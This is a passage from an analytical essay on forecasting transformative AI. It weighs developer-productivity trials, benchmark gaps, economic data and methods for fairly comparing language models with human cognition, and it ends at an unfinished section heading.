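For a forecast, it matters more whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is constant or growing. If satisfying a maintainer takes a fixed amount of ability beyond passing the tests, models become useful later than their scores suggest, by a fixed delay. If the gap widens, the delay grows. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. But this estimate comes from five models, and among those that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that scores overstate how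 much of the work is usable, but very weak evidence that the overstatement is growing.

Other test-makers base their tasks on paid work. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals write tasks from their own fields and keep them private, which limits contamination, and trained reviewers grade the whole result. This approach removes several of SWE-bench's faults, but not all, and costs much more. METR suspects that its warning about usefulness also applies to a version of GDPval. A reviewer who grades a finished document can't observe whether the employee who asked for it saved any time.

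### Does AI make programmers faster?

To find that out, researchers have to study people who use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look useful by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

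Programmers in a study by Becker and colleagues took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards, and the programmers knew them extremely well. The AI tools were those of February to June 2025.

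METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

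Leaving out even one task can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves nothing, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment records no saving. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. The trial that once gave sceptics their best number has become hard to repeat because developers find AI more useful, or at least believe they do.

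The qualification is needed because the programmers in the first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People can spend the time they save on things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a plain chart would have covered.

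Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

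Company records don't depend on people volunteering for a study or remembering their work accurately. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

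By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain since adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. But the developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

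The extra pull requests were not smaller or more trivial than before, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain came mostly from newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the product begun since 2022, but the 12% rise in older parts was too small to distinguish from zero. This agrees with the 2025 trial, which took place in large, old projects. Much of the world's important software is old, and test tasks that start from an empty folder do not measure how well AI works on it.

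### Why a large speed-up can have a small effect

At the same company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the rest. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and is a weak indicator of how easy the code will be to maintain.

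Reviewing had become the slow step. Moorhouse's limit of 25% for a researcher who hands a fifth of the work to AI comes from the same effect: the other four fifths still take 80 hours out of every 100, and 100/80 is 1.25. More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if AI is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
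|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

When AI can do only a fifth of a job, making it better at that fifth eventually adds almost nothing to output. A model could improve enormously on a coding test and barely change how quickly a company releases products. But the last column also gives sceptics a reason for caution, because output rises faster as AI takes over more of the work. Going from 20% to 50% of the work raises output from 1.25 to 2 times its original level, while going from 80% to 95% raises it from 5 to 20 times. If AI gradually takes over the remaining steps, years of disappointing effects could come before a sharp rise.

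The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before and that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but neither assumption is quite true. People can spend more time checking code when there is more of it, and when code takes less effort to write, some projects become worthwhile that nobody would have attempted before.

Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release. The downloads suggest a further limit outside the company, since customers have only so much use for new software.

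CircleCI, a company whose tools test and merge code, found a similar pattern in 28 million automated runs, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Total activity rose 59%, but the median team merged 7% less into the main version of its product, and the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. CircleCI sells a remedy for the problem these figures describe. O'Reilly also mentions an experiment outside programming, in which Harvard Business School researchers gave AI to 78 workers for tasks beyond their expertise. AI helped everyone equally in coming up with ideas, but people whose backgrounds were far from the task still did 13% worse than the experts at carrying them out.

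### What economic evidence implies about dates

Effects on the whole economy are harder to find than effects on programmers. In 2025 Fodor pointed to a large survey of workers in 11 Danish occupations where language models seemed especially useful. Adopting the models had changed earnings and working hours by less than 1%. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread loss of jobs in the United States, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not have caused the whole gap, because a general slump in hiring also hits beginners first.

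AI adoption has been steady so far. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take more than four years to reach half of all firms. Firms count as users whether they use AI for an occasional email or have reorganised around it, so the data can't show how extensively they use AI in their work.

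How much these modest effects should change a forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution has already begun. The probability of seeing effects this small might be 5% if it has begun and 90% if it has not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.06, which lowers the forecast from 20% to just over 1%.

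Suppose the same forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will be able to do most office work within two years. Small effects today are likely in either case, because today's systems can't do most office work and firms are slow to change. If the probability of small effects is 70% when such systems are two years away and 90% when they are not, the ratio is 0.78, and the forecast falls only to 16%.

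The difference between the two results matters more than the invented numbers. Sceptics can fairly cite weak economic effects against anyone who thinks the transformation is under way or expects it to follow soon after each new benchmark record. This evidence is much less useful against a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2028. Most of it is also out of date by the time anyone reads it. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a study published a year after its first measurements describes models with an eighth of the current horizon.

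People who expect transformative AI soon have a matching obligation to say when their explanation for today's small effects should stop applying. They can point to slow adoption and to the steps that AI cannot yet do, but without a date, that explanation would fit almost any year's figures. A forecaster who expects AI to do most office work by 2028 could predict, for example, that by the end of 2027 the number of software releases will grow nearly as fast as the amount of code, and that AI will help as much in old projects as in new ones. If neither happens, the forecaster should move the date back.

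## Comparing a language model with people fairly

When AI produces weak results at work, it may lack an ability that people have, or firms may just not have found a good way to use it yet. Fodor wanted forecasters to investigate the first possibility directly by comparing language models with human cognition in detail. Such comparisons can mislead. In 2022 researchers found that models handled nested grammar worse than people, and in 2023 another study concluded that a model understood people's beliefs about as well as a nine-year-old child. By the end of 2023 other researchers had overturned the first finding by changing the instructions and cast serious doubt on the second by changing the stories in the test.

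A fair comparison takes six steps, and each prevents a particular mistake.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Define the ability separately from the test | Treating a pass as the ability itself |
| Show that the test measures the ability in models as well as in people | Assuming that models solve the test the way people do |
| Match instructions, practice, tools and time | Mistaking a handicap for a lack of ability |
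| Test enough suitable people, and report how | Comparing the model with an imaginary person |
| Vary the questions | Rewarding a shortcut that works only on familiar ones |
| Look for evidence of how the answer arose | Inferring a human process from a human-like answer |

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish what someone can do from what they do on one occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can still panic and perform badly.

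Psychologists accept that a person can succeed at a task without having the ability it is meant to test, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers mostly allow only for the first case with language models, suspecting a trick when a model succeeds but assuming it lacks the ability when it fails. They call this an anthropocentric bias because researchers hold models to human standards without showing that those standards apply. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, similarly thinks that linguists may have been too quick to use the distinction between performance and competence to dismiss language models.

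Scientists who study animals have made both kinds of mistake, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from animal research. Dogs, for example, once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and then showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the treat. Later research showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. The horse Clever Hans, by contrast, seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was responding to cues that his owner gave unknowingly.

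The distinction can also become an excuse, since someone who believes a model has an ability can blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that linguists have long explained away people's grammatical errors in this way, often without independent evidence. Someone who blames a model's failure only on the conditions should say which change would remove the failure, and then make that change.

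### Defining the ability and checking the test

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about a false belief. In one such story, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne hides it under the couch. A child who understands that Sally doesn't know it was moved will say she'll look for it on the table.

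In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written stories of this kind to language models and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, a score he compared with that of six-year-olds. He concluded that we must either accept that models have theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure it in people.

Ullman rejected that choice (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). A test can work for children and not for machines, because we know other things about children. For example, they encounter far less language than a model does, so they are less likely to have picked up the answers from similar stories. Millière and Buckner make the same point about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test's validity depends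 on assumptions about who is taking it, and researchers have to check those assumptions again for a machine.

Much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from different definitions of it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it computes them in the same way. Most positive results support the first claim and most negative results challenge the second, so both sets can be correct. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass a self-recognition test by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer builds a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, but the test may still be a good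 one for children.

A forecaster who wants to know what work AI will do cares mainly about a model's answers. How the model reaches them also matters, because nobody can test it in every situation a job involves, and a general method is more likely than a collection of memorised cases to work in the untested ones.

A test can also be invalid in ways that make models look worse. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 is a single token, while a long number is split into several. A sum such as 100100100 + 999999 therefore partly tests how well the model handles the splitting. When researchers reduce this problem, models do much better at arithmetic.

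Researchers can check validity by using several different tests of the same ability, as Millière (2024) recommends in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. If a model can work out what people believe, it should do well on all of them, including tests that look nothing like the Sally story. Researchers should also rule out shortcuts. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. If researchers swapped the two rooms, a model relying on this shortcut would still answer "kitchen", which would now be wrong.

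### Matching instructions, tools and time

In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when other words come between them, as in "The keys that the man holds are rusty." Agreement is harder to follow when a second clause is nested inside the first, as in "The keys that the man who the dogs chase holds are rusty." The reader has to match "chase" with "dogs", "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys".

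In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt before each question, the models did as well as people or better. The models also handled sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

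Lampinen's experiment is good evidence that the original gap came from the conditions and not from a lack of grammatical ability, because he named the condition he thought was responsible, changed it and got the result he predicted. It doesn't show that a few written examples are exactly equivalent to a training session, and there is no human score for the most deeply nested sentences.

Hu and Frank (2024) studied the problem more systematically in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A task demand is anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability in question. For example, a researcher can test grammar by showing a model two sentences and asking which is more correct, but then the model also has to understand the question and answer it in the right form. The researcher can avoid these demands by checking which sentence the model gives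 a higher probability.

Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of four abilities in 13 openly available language models. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. They generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was usually greater for smaller models. This pattern was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but it didn't appear in the Pythia family of models. When Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training, its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

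Demanding tests can therefore exaggerate how fast an ability is growing. Suppose a small model can solve 60% of a set of problems but handles the format only half the time. If the two are independent, it scores 30%. A larger model can solve 80% of the problems and handles the format 95% of the time, so it scores 76%. The larger model's score is about two and a half times as high, but the ability the test is meant to measure has risen by only a third. The models Hu and Frank tested are small by today's standards, and the best current models rarely misunderstand a simple question. But longer and more realistic tasks bring new demands, such as finding files or operating unfamiliar software.

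Language models do badly on many problems if they have to answer at once, and much better if they have time to write out intermediate steps first. One theoretical reason is that a standard model cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its network. Companies now train reasoning models to use such steps, and these models often do better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they can write more. A model's score when it can write only a few steps may therefore be a poor guide to what it could do with more.

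Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more repetitions, with nothing else changed, it correctly favoured "glow sticks".

An hour of a person's time has no obvious equivalent in tokens. A researcher could give the person and the model as much time as they can use, to see what each is able to do, or give them the same budget in dollars, to see which is cheaper. Forecasts that require AI to work at roughly the cost of employing people need both comparisons.

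Access to tools can also affect how a model compares with people. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was rearranged, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program. People also have to count, but they can look back at the rearranged alphabet. Giving the model a programming tool makes sense if the aim is to isolate analogical reasoning, and it would be unfair to refuse a tool that the model would have in any real job.

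### Testing real people

Researchers often assume that people would answer their questions almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how well people do whenever possible. METR's study of coding shows why, since the maintainers rejected many of the human-written fixes too.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists what a report should include about such a human baseline. The report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the conditions and resources they had, and their results. It should also explain any differences between the participants' test and the model's. If it compares different statistics, such as a model's average score with the best person's score, it should justify the choice. Researchers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference,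 such as expert judgement.

The number of participants matters more than people tend to think. Suppose 15 out of 20 people solve a problem. The 95% confidence interval for their population's success rate is about 53% to 89%, so a model that solves the problem 85% of the time could be better or slightly worse than that population. If 150 out of 200 people solve it, the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%, and the model is probably better.

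The choice of people can change the result just as much. The same AI system could look very fast compared with the contractors METR timed on METR's own software, and rather slow compared with the people who maintain that software. The human baseline could be a student, a typical professional or a leading expert, and readers can rarely tell which from a headline about "human-level" AI.

Recent models also differ widely from one another. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points lower. People must therefore have scored at most about 75%, since GPT-5 can't have scored above 100%. Assuming a perfect human score would have made both models look worse than people.

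### Changing the questions

Ullman tested Kosinski's result by altering two of the stories slightly. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. The model, again correctly, gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Each of Ullman's changes should have led the model to drop its original answer.

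| Change to the story | Correct answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to say chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The second container | 94% |
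| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | On the box | 97% |
| Mark tells John beforehand that he will move the cat | In the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned how to multiply. The rule is sensible for judging whether a model has a general method. GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that should have made no difference. Ullman first reported that it gave the wrong answer when asked what Sam loves eating, another question about the transparent bag. He later found that an accidental double space in the prompt had caused the error. With a single space, the model favoured the correct answer.

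But a model might answer wrongly about the transparent bag because it doesn't understand what "transparent" implies, rather than because it lacks theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested explanations like this by adding a few words at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers and collecting 20 answers to each version. With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time.

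| Wording of the story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. GPT-4 seems to have missed that someone who looks at a clear container will recognise what is in it. Pi and colleagues concluded that models do more than match patterns but fall short of robust, human-like theory of mind. The second claim seems safer, because the last version of the story practically states what the character knows, and working out what someone knows from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind.

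James Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, although the models did much worse still. Hu and colleagues argue that as models improve, researners need more complicated stories to find their mistakes, and these stories also test memory, vocabulary and knowledge of the physical world. A good experiment therefore includes control questions. A researcher could ask, for example, whether a passer-by could see the popcorn. If the model gets this wrong, its mistake about Sam's belief is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

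All these results concern models from 2023 or earlier. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models got only two of Ullman's types of change completely wrong: the transparent containers in the story about the cat, and the change from "in" to "on". In a story about a flower that used the second change, a Claude model's summary of its reasoning called the problem a classic false-belief task, although the character could see where the flower was. The paper suggests that these stories are harder because the reader has to picture the scene.

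Reasoning models may well be better at understanding such stories. But Ullman's examples have been public since 2023, and he predicted that publishing them would spoil them for later researchers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tests too. Hu and colleagues are especially worried about companies that update a model after learning where it fails, because each update can remove another failure without giving the model a more general method. They recommend using open models that stay the same after release. Researchers testing the latest commercial models need new stories, and can't be sure those will stay private once they are sent to the company's servers.

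### Centaur and the meaning of a match

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in psychological experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments containing more than ten million human decisions. Centaur predicted people's choices well across many kinds of task, including some that differed from those in its training. After fine-tuning, the model's internal activity was also more similar to recordings of human brain activity. Binz and colleagues saw Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

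*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour well but denies that this makes it a model of how people think. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we would expect a close match whatever happens inside it. Many different processes can produce the same choices. Its similarity to human brain activity may arise simply because the model and the people were dealing with the same tasks.

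To support this, Da Pelo and colleagues used the two-step task, in which one choice usually leads to a particular second choice and people learn which routes bring the most reward. They gave other language models a description of the task but no special training on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the special training also showed a high similarity to brain activity.

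If systems that nobody considers a theory of the mind match people's choices about as well as Centaur does, Centaur's match is almost no evidence that it works like a human mind. The experiment covers only one task, so it doesn't challenge Centaur's broader success at prediction. It also doesn't show that Centaur's process differs from the human one.

Da Pelo and colleagues compare systems of this kind to aeroplanes, which fly but cannot explain how birds do it. This is a good objection to Centaur as a theory of psychology, but a weaker one to a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because aeroplanes can fly without working the way birds do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must be inferior if it differs from the human one. If a model has learned a general way to add numbers, it can add, even if no person would do it that way.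 A table of memorised sums would not count as being able to add, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain.

So a forecaster can accept most of the critique of Centaur and still expect AI to do the work that people do. But the forecaster then can't judge a model's other abilities from its exam results the way we do with people. When a person passes a medical exam, we can infer a lot about what else that person can do, because we know what other people with the same results can do. A model that reaches the same answers by a different process may have quite different weaknesses, so researchers have to test for those directly or find out how the process works.

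### Looking inside the model

Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes can distinguish what a character in a story believes from what is true in the story. This suggests that the models do more than repeat familiar phrases. But the internal patterns for beliefs shift when someone changes an irrelevant part of the prompt, which fits the unstable answers Ullman found.

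A probe shows only that a model contains a piece of information, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing wooden letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Suppose they find a pattern that seems to represent Sam's belief that the bag contains chocolate. If they change only that pattern to the one for popcorn, and the model now predicts that Sam will be surprised to find chocolate, they have evidence that the pattern helps produce the answer.

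Internal analysis can also reveal an ability that a test misses. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that was learning modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method while it was still scoring poorly on new sums. Its scores were poor because answers it had memorised earlier were interfering, and they rose later in training when those answers disappeared.

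Theory of mind is much harder to study in this way because psychologists disagree about how people work out each other's beliefs. People may use a theory of how beliefs lead to actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or rely on more superficial cues. Until psychologists know what people do, even a complete account of a model's calculations would not be enough to tell whether the model does the same. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers can find a recognisable mechanism that contributes little to a network's behaviour, and may read human concepts into what they find.

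Hu and Frank could not include models that companies offer only through an online service, because their method needs the probability of each word. Most of the strongest models are available only this way, so independent researchers do most of their internal analysis on weaker, open models. They can't be sure that the best models solve the same problems in the same way.

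## Deciding what a cognitive comparison says about dates

Suppose a fair comparison establishes that new employees remember what they learn at work for months and that the best language model does not. Fodor wanted forecasters to collect findings like this. But the finding describes one model on the day of the test, whereas a forecast concerns some later year. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to answer four more questions:

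1. Does transformative AI need this ability, or could a system do the same work without it?
2. How large is the gap?
3. How fast is it closing?
4. Can present methods close it, or does someone have to discover a new one first?

### Why a forecast needs all four answers

Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether poor memory will still be holding AI back in five years. The forecaster sees a 60% chance that transformative AI needs better memory, and a 50% chance that present methods can provide it. If they can, the size of the gap and its recent speed suggest an 80% chance that it will close within five years. If they can't, there is a 10% chance that someone will find a new method and get it working in time. The chance that memory will no longer stand in the way is then

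0.4 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.67.

The 0.4 is the chance that transformative AI never needed better memory. Each row of the table changes one or two of the answers.

| Change to the answers | Chance that memory is no obstacle in five years |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The gap is larger or closes more slowly, so 80% becomes 20% | 49% |
| Present methods certainly cannot close the gap | 46% |
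| Transformative AI certainly needs better memory | 45% |
| It certainly needs better memory, and present methods certainly cannot provide it | 10% |

The comparison with new employees shows only how large the gap is. A sceptic can get down to 10% only by being sure both that the ability is necessary and that present methods will fail. For an optimist, even 67% is just the chance of overcoming one obstacle, and there may be others.

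### One score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI's gaps across most of human cognition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built that theory from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

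GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The last column of the table gives the year in which each ability would reach 10 on a straight line through its two scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Full marks on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
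| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | Early 2029 |

The total rose 30 points in 29 months. At that rate the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, which gives the date in the bottom row. But the total can't keep rising at that rate unless other abilities speed up. Reading, writing and mathematics supplied a third of the gain and are already at their maximum. The three abilities that did not improve account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If every ability kept improving at its own rate until it reached the maximum of 10, the total would be about 74% in early 2029 and would never pass 77%.

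But a forecast of "never" is no more trustworthy than one of 2029. On-the-spot reasoning also scored zero in 2023, and a forecaster with only that score would have had no reason to expect 7 points by 2025. A zero for storing memories could mean that nobody knows how to give a model this ability, or that one design change would supply most of it. A forecaster can't tell which from the scores, because they contain no information about what present methods can do.

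The projected date also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to favour breadth, which is a reasonable way to define general intelligence but is unrelated to how much each ability contributes to economic change. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest, the line through the same two models would reach 100% in May 2031 instead of early 2029.

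It is also unclear whether transformative AI needs a full score. The speed tests include reaction time and moving a pointer, and the auditory tests include keeping a musical beat. A system could fail all of these and still transform drug research. A full score may also not be enough, because it represents one well-educated adult, while the first of Karnofsky's criteria requires AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a major technology. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score is not a direct predictor of automation.

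### Profiles instead of a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to compare AI with people without adding everything up into one total. They consider earlier schemes, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, too narrow and too weak in their comparisons with real people. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The list covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it.

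Testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might show, for example, that a system beats 95% of people at reasoning but 10% at learning.

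This describes the gap better than a single total, but percentages of people are awkward for measuring speed. Suppose people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and a model starts at 20 and gains 10 points a year. After two years it outperforms about 2% of people, and after six years about 98%. Its score rose at a constant rate, but the percentage barely changed for the first two years and then rose sharply.

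Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with outside researchers to build more. Forecasters will need at least two rounds of results to see a trend. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, which partly answers whether the abilities are necessary. A forecaster would still have to find out whether transformative AI requires those tasks. To predict economic effects, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems in actual use.

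### A gap that closed in 15 months

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people averaged 60%, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

A sceptic argued on an internet forum that this was clear evidence that AI had far less than human-level general intelligence. The sceptic also argued that there were problems easy for people and hard for AI, that progress on them was slow or non-existent, and that together these facts were strong enough evidence against AGI in the very near term. The first claim was reasonable. The second depended on the speed of progress, and by July 2026 the best scores had passed 90%, though the sceptic had admitted to having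 no idea how long the test would last.

The same writer maintained that a high score would not be evidence of human-level intelligence, although a low score was evidence against it. Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is AGI, but if failing it makes early AGI less likely, passing it must make early AGI more likely. Suppose a sceptic in April 2025 gave AGI by 2032 a 5% chance. The sceptic also gave models an 80% chance of passing ARC-AGI-2 by mid-2026 if AGI was coming by 2032, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Failure would have lowered the forecast to just under 2%, so success should raise it to between 9% and 10%.

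A low score on a new test of this kind is also weaker evidence than it seems. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so the first models tested on a new version will probably score badly whether AGI is three years away or fifty. The time AI takes to catch up with people on the test is more informative than the size of the initial gap.

### Two scores for the same model

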